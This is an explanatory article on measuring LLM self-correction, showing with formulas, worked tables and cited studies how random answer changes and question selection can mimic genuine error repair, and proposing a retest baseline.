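# Telling real self-correction from chance when AI models revise their answers

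## How random answer changes can look like self-correction

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can be shown its own answer to a question and asked to look for mistakes and answer again. In research on these models, *self-correction* means that a wrong answer becomes right because the model's review found or repaired the error. Reliable self-correction would be valuable because it needs no further training and no human checker. Researchers usually look for it by comparing a model's accuracy (the share of questions it gets right) before and after the review on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers.

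Accuracy can also rise without self-correction, because models often give a different answer the second time, and on some sets of questions a random change is more likely to help than to hurt. *Answer churn* means changes between a first and a later answer that are unrelated to whether the first was right. Churn and self-correction can produce the same accuracy before and after revision, so an evaluator needs more than those two figures to tell them apart.

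### Answer, critique, revised answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a three-prompt procedure that several later experiments share. The first prompt asks the question, and the reply also serves as the baseline. The second asks the model to write a critique of that reply. The third asks the question again with the critique included, and the new answer replaces the old one whether or not it is better. Some experiments skip the written critique and ask directly for a revised answer.

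Huang and colleagues used the term *intrinsic self-correction* for cases where a model revises its answer without outside feedback, such as a correct label, a tool result or input from another model. If an answer key stops the review as soon as the answer is right, the model doesn't have to judge whether its answer is right, which is the hard part. Without such help, the model has only the information it had when it first answered, and in their tests accuracy mostly fell.

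### Four outcomes for each item

Marking the first and revised answers to an item as right or wrong gives four possible outcomes: right-right, right-wrong, wrong-right and wrong-wrong. A right-wrong item is a *damage* and a wrong-right item is a *repair*. The wrong-wrong group can also include changed answers, because a model can replace one wrong answer with another without affecting the score.

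The first score counts the right-right items plus the damages. The second counts the right-right items plus the repairs. Subtract one from the other and the right-right items cancel:

net gain = (repairs − damages) / number of items

That is the whole change in accuracy. It is also worth dividing each count by the group it came from. The *repair rate* is the share of wrong first answers that the model repaired, and the *damage rate* is the share of right first answers that it damaged. If A is the first accuracy, then

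net gain = (1 − A) × repair rate − A × damage rate

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) published the four counts for several models that anyone can download. Two useful cases to compare are Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short texts.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, maths | Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no |
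|---|---|---|
| Right-right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right-wrong (damage) | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong-right (repair) | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong-wrong | 708 | 227 |
| Accuracy before and after | 17.4%, 43.0% | 89.3%, 88.2% |
| Repair rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Damage rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |

Both models corrected wrong answers at the same rate. The smaller model changed right answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger model's rate, but its accuracy rose 25.5 points while the larger model's fell 1.1. Most of this difference comes from their initial accuracy. The smaller model started with 1,089 wrong answers and only 230 right ones, while the larger model started with more right answers than wrong ones. A net gain therefore depends heavily on initial accuracy, regardless of whether the model can find its own mistakes.

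### Random switching pulls a score towards chance

Suppose answers are changed at random, without using the model's judgement. Each question has k options, one of them correct, and the model first gets a share A of the questions right. We then pick a share m of all its answers at random, regardless of whether they are right, and change each to one of the other options with equal probability. We call this a *forced change* because every picked answer has to change.

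A right answer that moves always becomes wrong, so the damages come to Am. A wrong answer that moves has k − 1 places to go, only one of them correct, so the repairs come to (1 − A)m/(k − 1). The new accuracy is what survives plus what arrives:

new accuracy = A(1 − m) + (1 − A)m/(k − 1)

Subtracting the starting score A leaves a change of m(1 − kA)/(k − 1). Since m and k − 1 are both positive, the score rises exactly when A is below 1/k, the level expected from blind guessing. This movement of a score towards the level of random answers is called *regression to chance*.

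Here is the formula at work on three sets of 1,000 four-option questions, with 30% of the answers switched each time.

| | Hard set | Middling set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 100 | 250 | 800 |
| Damages | 30 | 75 | 240 |
| Wrong answers that move | 270 | 225 | 60 |
| Repairs | 90 | 75 | 20 |
| Accuracy before and after | 10%, 16% | 25%, 25% | 80%, 58% |

On the hard set, a write-up could report 90 repaired answers and a score that rose by more than half, even though the answers were switched without any review. The same switching sharply lowers the score on the easy set. Someone who ran only these two experiments might draw the plausible conclusion that review helps on hard questions and hurts on easy ones.

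A model can score below blind guessing if the wrong options are misleading, or if someone picked the questions because models get them wrong.

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) derived this expression in *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* to describe random slips in a model's answers, and Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) restated it in *Refining Over Resampling*. Both groups assumed a model that starts above chance, where random changes lower accuracy. A model that starts below chance is more likely to mislead an evaluator, because random changes then raise accuracy and can look like self-correction.

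Further rounds continue the pull. With four options and 30% switching, each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 25%. The hard set goes from 10% to 16%, then 19.6%, then 21.8%, and the easy set slides from 80% to 58%, 44.8% and 36.9%. (Very heavy switching overshoots: if every answer on the hard set had to move, the score would jump to 30%.)

An accuracy curve that climbs smoothly and levels off is therefore weak evidence of self-correction. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models repeated review by assuming constant repair and damage rates. Accuracy then approaches the repair rate divided by the sum of the two rates, whatever its starting value. When the researchers gave Llama3-8B sets of first answers that ranged from 0% to 100% correct, accuracy always converged on the same value. Random switching among k answer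 options also has constant rates. Its damage rate is m and its repair rate is m/(k − 1), so accuracy approaches 1/k. Both processes produce the same shape of curve, so the informative part is the level at which it flattens.

Treating all options as equally likely is a simplification, because some wrong options are more attractive than others. With open-ended answers, such as the numbers in a maths problem, there are so many possible wrong answers that 1/k is close to zero and blind switching almost never corrects an error. Forced change therefore cannot explain Llama-3.1-8B's 25.5-point gain on maths, but other mechanical causes might, such as a first answer in a form the grader could not read.

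### Answering again from scratch

A model can also change its answers at random when nothing forces them to change. Language models draw each word from a set of probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time. In a *free redraw*, the model draws a new answer from its own distribution, independently of its first answer, and may pick the same option again.

Suppose a model has probability p of answering an item correctly on each independent attempt. The chance that it answers right and then wrong is p(1 − p), the same as the chance that it answers wrong and then right. This holds however hard the item is, so a free redraw has no expected net gain on an unselected set. Unlike forced change, it also doesn't move the score towards 1/k.

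Random answer changes still produce repairs. If a model answers 100 items twice, with an independent 60% chance of being right each time, the expected result is 24 repairs (wrong to right) and 24 damages (right to wrong). Each repair will come with a plausible explanation of what was wrong the first time, and any of them would look like a convincing example of self-correction in a paper.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the model Qwen3-8B on the same 200 maths problems twice, with no training or review in between. They set the model to pick its most probable word at every step, which in principle should make the two runs identical. Even so, six problems went from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong.

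A redraw can also make a model seem more inclined to fix errors than to introduce them. In the 100-item example, the repair rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%, and the damage rate is 24 out of 60, or 40%. The counts are equal, and the rates differ only because the model started with more right answers than wrong ones. The Llama-3.1-70B figures above show a similar pattern. Damages outnumber repairs, even though the repair rate is 35.0% and the damage rate is only 5.4%.

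The expected gain is zero only if all the items are used. If we keep only the 40 that the model first got wrong, the same redraw takes accuracy from 0% to 60%, with no damages because none of the first answers were correct. This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of people or items selected for an extreme first score to score less extremely the next time. A teacher who retests the ten worst pupils the day after a spelling test will usually see their average improve with no lesson in between. Some of the ten are poor spellers, but others were tired or happened to get words they didn't know. Regression to the mean moves scores towards each pupil's own usual level, whereas regression to chance moves them towards the level of guessing.

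The effect can appear even when researchers did not set out to select cases. Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, had GPT-3.5 write several candidate answers to each question, critique them all and then give a final answer. They found that reflection helped most where the candidates were mostly wrong and did harm where they were mostly right. In one version, they planted bad candidates that the model had written in reply to slightly altered questions. A model that ignored those candidates and answered the original question afresh would also do better than the candidates when they were mostly wrong, and worse when they were nearly all right. But random answer changes do not obviously explain why reflection stayed useful up to about 50% right candidates on hard questions but only 20% on easy ones.

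### Two results side by side

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 200 expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. All five scored higher after reviewing their answers, even though four of them changed more than half of their initially correct answers to wrong ones.

Claude Haiku 4.5 began with 22 right answers. When it revised, it changed 17 of them to wrong answers and repaired 22 others, so its score rose from 11% to 13.5%. Random switching with the same damage rate would produce 22 repairs if the questions had about seven options each, but Stav and colleagues do not report the guessing level, so readers cannot check this. A free redraw fits about as well, since it would produce roughly equal numbers of repairs and damages, and 22 is close to 17. The gain may still be partly real, but the four counts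 are not evidence that it is.

The same model, Haiku, showed a very different pattern on 234 logic puzzles in which it had to set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula held. Such solutions are hard to find but easy to check. On review, Haiku repaired 42 answers and damaged none. A free redraw would be expected to damage as many as it repaired, and random switching would break nearly every correct solution it touched, so the changes clearly fell on answers that were wrong. The cause is still debatable, because the review prompt asked for a clause-by-clause check and the first prompt did not.

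### Prompts that force a change

Although models read the answers they review, the wording of the request can push them a good way towards random switching. One common critique prompt, which Liu and colleagues took from earlier experiments, is "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The next prompt begins "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer". If the first answer was right, a model that follows these instructions has to invent a problem, and on a multiple-choice question it can only "improve" its answer by choosing a different option.

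Liu and colleagues show this happening on a question about where to find a snake in tall grass. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "field". When told to find problems, it objected that snakes also live in forests and changed its answer to "tropical forest". When asked neutrally to verify the answer, it kept "field".

Liu and colleagues then counted how often GPT-3.5 changed its answers for better or worse on 1,221 everyday-knowledge questions with five options each. With the neutral wording, the model corrected 12 wrong answers and changed 11 right answers to wrong ones. With the "find problems" wording, it corrected 32 but spoiled 149, and accuracy fell from 75.9% to 66.3%. They treat the extra changes as random ones that the prompt forces the model to make.

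Their counts show that the changes were not quite random. The model switched 224 answers, including 43 moves from one wrong option to another. If those switches had been random, the new accuracy would have been 63.1% by the formula above, about three points lower than the real figure. The model changed 26% of its wrong answers and only 16% of its right ones. So it had some ability to pick out its wrong answers, or at least a tendency to change the ones it was less sure of, which would also appear if it simply redrew its answers. The gap between the two rates was far too small to keep accuracy from falling, because right answers outnumbered wrong ones by three to one.

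Other evidence points the same way:

- Zhang held the first answers fixed and tried five review instructions on 11 models, using the yes/no questions. All five lowered accuracy on average. The neutral one did the least harm, and the more forceful instructions to switch added more damages than repairs.
- *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark in materials science, records 342 answers that got worse under review and 233 that got better. About 70% of the damage came from "finding" false problems in right answers. Losses were largest on the easy questions, as they would be under random switching.
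- In a proofreading case from *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-4o reported one error when the prompt gave no number and exactly six when the prompt led it to expect six. The extra five were trivial or were not errors at all. Gemini 2.5 Flash, led to expect five errors in a similar test, reported two, so not every model gives way.

Evidence from models' internal activity also hints that giving up a wrong answer and giving up a right one are partly the same act. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) trained a probe (a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activity) to separate wrong answers that the model corrected from wrong answers that it kept. When applied to right answers, the same probe could partly predict which ones the model would abandon, scoring between 0.57 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signal is modest,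 and it comes from three fairly small models whose replies the experiment had cut short.

In most of these examples, forceful prompts lower the score, which at least warns an evaluator that something may be wrong. But if the model starts below the chance level of 1/k on a multiple-choice set, the same forceful prompt would raise the score, and a researcher comparing several wordings would be tempted to pick it as the best way to elicit self-correction.

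### What the evaluator has to find out

The first question is whether the score rose more than random answer changes would raise it, and that baseline is seldom zero. In the four-option example, forced random switching raised the score by six points on the hard set and lowered it by 22 on the easy one. A review that gained five points on the hard set would therefore have done worse than random switching, while one that lost five on the easy set would have done far better. With a free redraw, the expected change is zero on an unselected set, with some scatter, and well above zero on a set of known failures.

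The net gain does not show whether the changes targeted errors. Random switching improved accuracy on the hard set without targeting them, while GPT-3.5 changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones and still lost nearly ten points. An evaluator has to look at which answers changed and compare them with the answers that would have changed anyway.

One round of the three-prompt procedure takes three calls to the model, while a plain answer takes one. Those three calls could instead produce three *fresh attempts*, which are new answers generated without seeing the first one, and the most common of these may well be better than the revised answer. Revision can also make correct answers wrong. Llama-3.1-8B made the largest gain in the table of outcomes above, but nearly one in five of its initially correct answers were wrong by the end.

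## Choosing test items without building in a gain

The choice of questions for a self-correction test can produce a gain by itself. An evaluator might pick questions the model has just failed, since they contain the errors to correct, but the model would get some of them right just by answering again from scratch. Sorting questions into "hard" and "easy" can have the same effect, and so can using a benchmark whose makers kept only the questions that models failed.

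### Retesting only the failures

Medical researchers dealt with regression to the mean long before anyone tested language models. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) describes programmes that enrol people because their costs, use of care or clinical measurements are unusually high. When these figures then fall back, evaluators often credit the programme. Patients can also select themselves. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* explains that people tend to seek treatment when their symptoms peak, so they enter a study when they are worse than usual and then return to normal. If the symptoms keep fluctuating as before, the later improvement is as large as the worsening that brought the patients in.

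A simple formula gives the size of the effect. Several versions appear in *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*, a review of methods for health studies. When scores are equally spread out both times, it is

expected second score = average + r × (first score − average)

where r is the correlation between first and second scores. Suppose a class averages 70 on a test and one pupil scores 40. With a correlation of 0.8, the pupil's expected score on a retest is 46. With 0.28, the correlation in a simulation of 200 people in *Regressive research*, it is about 62. Only a perfect correlation removes the effect.

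The formula also applies to failed questions, which have a first score of 0. If a model has overall accuracy A and retest correlation r, it should get a fraction A(1 − r) of them right on a fresh attempt. A model with 60% accuracy and a retest correlation of 0.5 would get 30% of its failed questions right without reviewing its first answers.

Retesting only the items a model got wrong also hides any correct answers that revision would have made wrong. Telling the model that its answer was wrong reveals part of the answer key.

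### Sorting questions by the run under review

Some evaluators have the model review its answer to every question but report results for hard and easy questions separately. This is misleading if they classify questions as hard because the model did badly on them in the same run that it then revises.

Suppose a benchmark has 40 topics with ten questions each, and a model has a 60% chance of answering any question correctly. No topic is harder than any other, but luck will spread the topic scores out. The ten lowest-scoring topics will average about 41% and the ten highest about 79%. If the model answers everything again, both groups should score about 60%. The results would show a 19-point gain on the "hard" topics and a 19-point loss on the "easy" ones.

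In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found a crossing of this kind between two versions of Llama, an open model from Meta. Both versions answered each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Overall accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 38.6%. But among questions the older version got right at most 20% of the time, 163 reliably improved and none got worse. Among those it got right at least 80% of the time, none improved and 105 got worse.

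Cacioli attributes this asymmetry to regression, and points out that other patterns, such as Llama's losses in physics, need a different explanation. The analysis also left out questions that both versions always failed. So a question that the older version failed all ten times stayed in only if the newer version got it right at least once, which builds in some of the improvement.

### Question sets on which models score below chance

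Even an evaluator who doesn't filter questions may use a benchmark whose makers did. Stav and colleagues took their 200 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that they tried each proposed question on leading models of the time. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one model got it right.

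Many questions pass such a filter by chance. If six models guessed blindly at questions with five options, about 66% of the questions would pass. The models would average 10% on those questions during the filtering and 20% the next time, so their accuracy would double even though the models had not improved.

That regression happens when a model gives a new first answer, so it doesn't affect a later comparison between first and revised answers. But the filter also favours questions with a tempting wrong option. Newer models may choose the same option and score worse than guessing on their first answers, in which case anything that pushes them towards switching at random will raise their scores.

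Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, chose such items on purpose. Six models had to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45, and the 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. DeepSeek V4 got 23% of the matches right, while random matching would get 33%. A "review" that randomly shuffled DeepSeek's labels would therefore gain ten points.

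The multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam have at least five options, so blind guessing scores at most 20% on average. Four of the five models that Stav and colleagues tested started below that level. The last column of this table gives the repairs expected from random switching, assuming that it damaged the same share of right answers and that every question had exactly five options. With more options, random switching would repair fewer answers.

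| Model | Accuracy before and after | Repairs | Damages | Repairs expected from random switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 9.5%, 12.5% | 18 | 12 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0%, 13.5% | 22 | 17 | 34 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5%, 20.0% | 30 | 17 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5%, 23.5% | 31 | 17 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2%, 35.4% | 17 | 15 | 7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gained the least, and Stav and colleagues suggest that stronger models may benefit less from review. But random switching would have lowered its score by almost five points and raised Mistral Large's by about eight. Relative to that baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best and the two weakest models did worst. The size of the gain is therefore a poor way to rank models that start on different sides of chance. Gemini's result still doesn't show that it found its errors, because its 17 repairs and 15 damages are also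 about what a free redraw would produce.

The Gemini 2.5 Pro percentages are also consistent with a total of 161 questions rather than 200. Stav and colleagues dropped any question on which a model stalled, timed out or refused, so the models' results do not all cover the same questions. If a model stalls more often on difficult questions, dropping the ones it stalled on leaves it with an easier set.

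Keeping only the questions a model failed also picks up questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers those correctly is marked wrong. After auditing samples of Humanity's Last Exam, its makers estimated that experts disagree with about 15% of the public answers. When the key is wrong, a revision recorded as a repair may have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

### Design fixes

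The standard remedy in medicine is a control group. Researchers select everyone in the same way, leave some people untreated and count only the difference between the groups as the treatment's effect. People can also serve as their own controls. *Many continuous variables should be analyzed using the relative scale* examines drugs that keep the airways open during exercise. The drugs seemed to help most where exercise had narrowed the airways most, a pattern that regression to the mean would also produce. But when 45 participants took the exercise test twice on a placebo, the slope relating the change between tests to the starting value was −0.153, compared with −0.691 in the main analysis. Regression was present but far too small to explain the whole pattern.

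Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke (2008), in *Regression toward the mean*, offer a way to test for an effect beyond regression in studies with no control group. The test uses a range of plausible population averages, so it works even when the true average is unknown. Evaluators of language models seldom need this method, because they can get a control by having the model answer the same question again without any review.

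The most useful fix for a self-correction test is to run the model on every question a few times, sort the questions by the results, then discard those answers and collect new first answers for the model to revise. In the 40-topic example, the "hard" topics would then score about 60% both on the new first answers and after a redraw, and the false gain would disappear. A few runs per question may be enough. Cacioli estimated that three answers to each give a reliability of 0.90 (on a scale where 1 means no measurement noise), although that figure comes from four small models on one benchmark.

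Other models can also supply the difficulty ratings. That removes the tested model's luck from the sorting, but models often share mistakes, so the tested model may still score below chance on a band that other models found hard. The evaluator should therefore report, for each band, the number of questions, the accuracy of the new first answers and the guessing level, which is the average of one divided by the number of options. A gain from 12% in a band where guessing would score 20% needs much more support than the same gain in a band that starts at 50%.

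The model should review every question in each band, including those it got right. If there are too many to review, the evaluator can draw random samples of right and wrong first answers and weight the results to match their true proportions. For example, if the evaluator samples 100 of 800 right answers, each one the model changes to a wrong answer counts as eight.

### Do weaker models correct more of their errors?

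Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reported that the strongest of three models repaired the smallest share of its errors, which he called an "accuracy-correction paradox". Li gave each model 500 of the more complex problems from GSM8K, the grade-school maths set, and kept the ones it got wrong. He then gave the model back its own solution to each and asked it to verify the solution and correct any errors. The 95% intervals below show the range of true repair rates that fit the data reasonably well.

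| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| First accuracy | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Errors retested | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Repaired | 5 (16.7%) | 45 (26.8%) | 43 (29.1%) |
| 95% interval | 6–35% | 20–34% | 22–37% |
| Repaired within three rounds | 6 (20.0%) | 114 (67.9%) | 90 (60.8%) |

The intervals for a single review overlap widely. Overlap doesn't by itself rule out a significant difference, but a standard test of two proportions gives p-values of about 0.24 for DeepSeek against GPT-3.5 and 0.16 for DeepSeek against Claude, both well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Three more repairs would have put DeepSeek level with GPT-3.5, and it made exactly three more when Li added a hint, written by the model itself, about where the error was. (Li concludes that these hints hurt all three models, but they lowered the repair rate only for GPT-3.5 and Claude.) The paradox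 has nevertheless begun to be cited as a finding, for example by Lee.

The three-round results differ clearly, so the models' errors probably differ in some way. But this doesn't show that the weaker models were better at correcting themselves, because Li never had the models answer the failed problems again without a review.

Two imaginary models show why this matters. Neither has any ability to detect an error, and each "reviews" a problem by solving it again.

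- The first has a 70% chance of being right on every problem. Out of 500 it gets 350 right and 150 wrong. On a second try it gets 105 of the 150 right, a repair rate of 70%.
- The second always solves the same 470 problems and never solves the other 30. It repairs none of them.

If a test covered only the errors, the weaker model would appear to correct 70% of its mistakes and the stronger one 0%, a far bigger paradox than Li's. If the weaker model also reviewed its 350 right answers, we would expect it to make 105 of them wrong, and its net gain would be zero.

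Real models fall somewhere between these two. By the formula for failed questions, fresh attempts alone would reproduce Li's repair rates if the retest correlation were 0.82 for DeepSeek and about 0.6 for the other two models. The actual correlations are unknown. The four small models that Cacioli tested had correlations between 0.74 and 0.96 on other questions, so the correlations for Li's other two models may also be above 0.6, in which case churn would not explain all their repairs. Li also had the models pick their most probable word at each step, which makes an identical prompt give nearly identical answers. Much of the churn would then come from the new wording of the review prompt. A fair control would need to change the wording by a similar amount without asking for a review.

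Some of Li's other results look like what repeated solving would produce. If each round gave every remaining error the same chance of being fixed as the single review did, and fixed errors stayed fixed, three rounds would fix 61% of GPT-3.5's errors and 64% of Claude's. Li measured 68% and 61%. When asked separately whether its 148 wrong solutions were correct, Claude called only 15 of them wrong, yet it fixed 43. Li accepts that some models may fix errors by accident when they solve the problem again. GPT-3.5 called 82% of its wrong solutions wrong, but Li asked only about wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%.

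Li's own explanation is the "error depth hypothesis". On this view, weaker models make many shallow errors, such as arithmetic slips, which they can fix when they look again. Stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, and looking again doesn't help. This is plausible, and some evidence supports it, since calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. But the models classified their own errors, which Li acknowledges as a limitation. DeepSeek's shares of 44%, 33% and 22% also cannot come from 30 errors. They fit a total of nine, 18 or 27, so the classification apparently missed some.

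Faulty answer keys could add to the pattern. If ten of the 500 keys were wrong, they would account for a third of DeepSeek's 30 failures but only about 6% of GPT-3.5's, and even good reviewing would not fix those failures.

The error-depth and churn explanations partly overlap. A model that misreads a problem will probably misread it again, so deep errors should survive both a fresh attempt and a review, while shallow ones should often disappear under either. But if only churn is at work, review and a fresh attempt should repair the same share of errors in every model. If review does fix shallow errors, it should repair more than a fresh attempt does, and its advantage should be larger on arithmetic slips than on misreadings. To test this, an evaluator could have people classify the errors, then compare slips and misreadings on problems that each model solves equally often on fresh attempts,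 say three times in ten. If review still repaired more of the slips, that would support the error-depth explanation, because churn alone would not produce the difference.

### Smaller losses on harder questions

The materials science benchmark *MatSciBench* avoids most of these selection problems. Five models reviewed all their answers, right or wrong, to 1,025 text-only questions. The difficulty ratings came from the length of six models' responses, not from whether the tested model had just failed. The answers are numbers or formulas, so the chance of guessing correctly is close to zero.

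The 342 damages and 233 repairs from that review come to a net loss of 2.1 points. The loss was 2.6 points on easy questions, 1.8 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. The benchmark's developers attribute the smaller loss on harder questions to there being fewer right answers to damage and more errors to fix.

Churn alone predicts the first of these. If the 233 repairs came from a free redraw, the redraw would also cause about 233 damages. The other 109 damages could come from the review prompt, which told the models to find problems. Based on the reported accuracies, about 3,450 of the 5,125 first answers were right, so these extra damages affected about 3.2% of them. If that share were the same at every level of difficulty, the loss would shrink in proportion to starting accuracy. It would match the reported figures if the models had first got about 82% of the easy questions right, 57% of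 the medium ones and 35% of the hard ones.

The second reason, that review fixes more real errors on hard questions, needs separate evidence. Models give more wrong answers to hard questions, so both review and a fresh attempt have more errors to fix. To support the claim, the experiment would have had to show that review fixes wrong answers on hard questions at a higher rate than answering again does, and it did not include that comparison.

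The decline on hard questions may be noise. The benchmark has only 209 hard questions, including some with images that these models did not review, so a 1.1-point loss across five models is a net change of at most about 11 answers. If answers changed between right and wrong at the same rate in every difficulty band, the 1.5-point gap between easy and hard questions has a standard error of at least 1.2 points.

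## Measuring how often answers change without any review

An evaluator can find out how many of a model's revisions would have happened anyway by having it answer the same questions several times with no review and counting how often its answers change. Psychologists similarly give people the same test more than once to measure its *test-retest reliability*.

### The reliability of a score and of a change

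To measure a test's reliability, psychologists usually give it to the same people twice and correlate the two sets of scores. A correlation of 0.8 means that about 80% of the variation in scores at one sitting reflects lasting differences between people. The rest is noise from things that change between sittings, such as tiredness or lucky guesses. The correlation also depends on who takes the test. If everyone has nearly the same ability, it will be low even when each score is quite precise.

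Changes in score are harder to measure than scores. The noise of both sittings goes into the difference, while much of the lasting ability cancels out. For two scores with the same spread, *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives this formula:

reliability of the difference = (R₁ + R₂ − 2C) / (2 − 2C)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, and C is the correlation between them. If both reliabilities are 0.9 and the correlation is 0.8, the difference between the scores has a reliability of only 0.5. In *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents*, reaction times in a colour-naming task had reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93, but scores calculated from the differences between them had reliabilities of only 0.02 to 0.25.

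If nobody's true score changes, C equals the reliability of the test and the formula gives zero. The same applies when a model answers a question set twice without review, because its chance of getting each item right is the same both times. The items it "repairs" are therefore random, and another pair of runs would produce a different list.

An average change can still be easy to detect. If coaching raised every pupil's score by exactly five points, any differences between their measured gains would be noise, but the average gain would be easy to see in a large class. *Reliability of measurement and power of significance tests based on differences* (1993) explains that reliability depends on the ratio of true variation to noise, while the power to detect a change depends on the absolute size of each. An evaluator may therefore be able to show that review raised a model's accuracy without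 knowing which corrections the review caused.

### Practice effects and reliable change

People tend to score higher when they retake a test, even without any teaching in between. This matters in practice because as many as 25% to 50% of applicants in some settings take ability tests more than once (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007, *Retesting in selection*). *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of ways to produce test questions by computer, reports average gains of about 0.4 standard deviations on an identical test and 0.2 on an alternative version. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* lists three kinds of cause: a real increase in ability, less interference from things the test isn't meant to measure, and better test-taking skills.

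None of these should affect a language model's fresh attempts, because the model has no memory of the earlier ones. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that human test-takers can't completely forget their previous thoughts. If a model's accuracy climbs steadily from the first run to the fifth, the evaluator should suspect a fault, such as earlier answers leaking into the prompt or the provider updating the model.

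Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, proposed a *reliable change index* to tell whether a therapy patient had changed by more than the noise in the test. It divides the patient's change by the spread of changes that noise alone would produce:

index = (second score − first score) / (SD × √(2(1 − r)))

SD is the standard deviation of scores and r is the test-retest reliability. In Jacobson and Truax's example, SD is 7.5 and r is 0.80, so the denominator is 4.74. A patient whose score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 has an index of 3.16. They count anything above 1.96 as a reliable improvement, because noise alone would produce a change that large in either direction less than 5% of the time. On this test, a reliable improvement is a gain of at least 9.3 points.

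The original index does not correct for gains from practice. Later researchers often subtract the average gain of an untreated control group first. *Cognitive Sequelae of Silent Ischemic Lesions Following Carotid Artery Stenting* used this correction when tracking patients' mental abilities after a procedure to widen a neck artery.

### The retest formula for right-or-wrong answers

Let pᵢ be a model's chance of answering item i correctly on each independent attempt, and let A be its average accuracy. Over two attempts, the chance that the answer changes from right to wrong is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the chance that it changes from wrong to right is the same. The *flip share*, F, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all items, which is the share of items we expect to change in each direction.

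F can also be written in terms of the retest correlation r. A single right-or-wrong score has variance A(1 − A). The part of this that comes from lasting differences between items is the variance of the pᵢ, so

r = variance of pᵢ / (A(1 − A))

The average of pᵢ² is A² plus the variance of pᵢ. That gives

F = A − average of pᵢ² = A − A² − rA(1 − A) = A(1 − A)(1 − r)

Dividing F by the share of wrong first answers, 1 − A, gives a repair rate of A(1 − r), the formula used earlier for failed questions. Dividing F by A gives a damage rate of (1 − A)(1 − r). Lucky guesses need no separate treatment because pᵢ already includes them.

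Take 1,000 items, half of them easy for the model and half hard:

| | Easy half (p = 0.9) | Hard half (p = 0.3) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Right at first | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Right, then wrong | 45 | 105 | 150 |
| Wrong, then right | 45 | 105 | 150 |

Accuracy is 60% both times, and 15% of the items flip each way. The variance of pᵢ is 0.09, so r is 0.09/0.24, or 0.375. Simply answering again repairs 150 of the 400 wrong answers, or 37.5%, and damages 150 of the 600 right ones, or 25%. (The repair rate and r are equal here only by coincidence.)

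Since r can't be negative under these assumptions, the formula also implies that fresh attempts can't be expected to repair more than a share A of the errors. In the first section's table, Llama-3.1-8B began with 17.4% accuracy on maths and repaired 35.0% of its errors, about twice that limit. Repeating the first prompt would not produce this result, although changing the prompt or answer format might.

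The flip share also gives a reliable change index for a whole benchmark. When a model answers N items twice without review, the difference between its two scores has a standard deviation of √(2F/N). For 200 items like those in the table, the standard deviation is 3.9 percentage points. A net gain of less than about 7.6 points would not count as reliable by Jacobson and Truax's criterion.

### Running the baseline

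The procedure is short:

1. Give the model the original question prompt K times per item, each time in a new conversation and with the same settings.
2. For each item, count the correct answers, c, and calculate c(K − c)/(K(K − 1)).
3. Average the results over all items to get F, and average c/K to get A.
4. Divide F by 1 − A for the baseline repair rate and by A for the baseline damage rate. If r is needed, it is 1 − F/(A(1 − A)).

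The expression in step 2 gives the share of ordered pairs of attempts in which the first is right and the second is wrong, which is c(K − c) out of K(K − 1). If three of five attempts are right, the result is 6/20, or 30%. Multiplying 3/5 by 2/5 gives 24%. This method's result is too low on average because it also pairs each attempt with itself. The shortfall is a fifth with five attempts and a half with two, and adding more items does not reduce it. Wang derives an equivalent correction.

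Another shortcut, measuring how much the overall score varies between runs, discards most of the information. In Wang's simulation of 100 items with five attempts each, estimates from the overall score had about 500 times the variance of estimates from the individual items.

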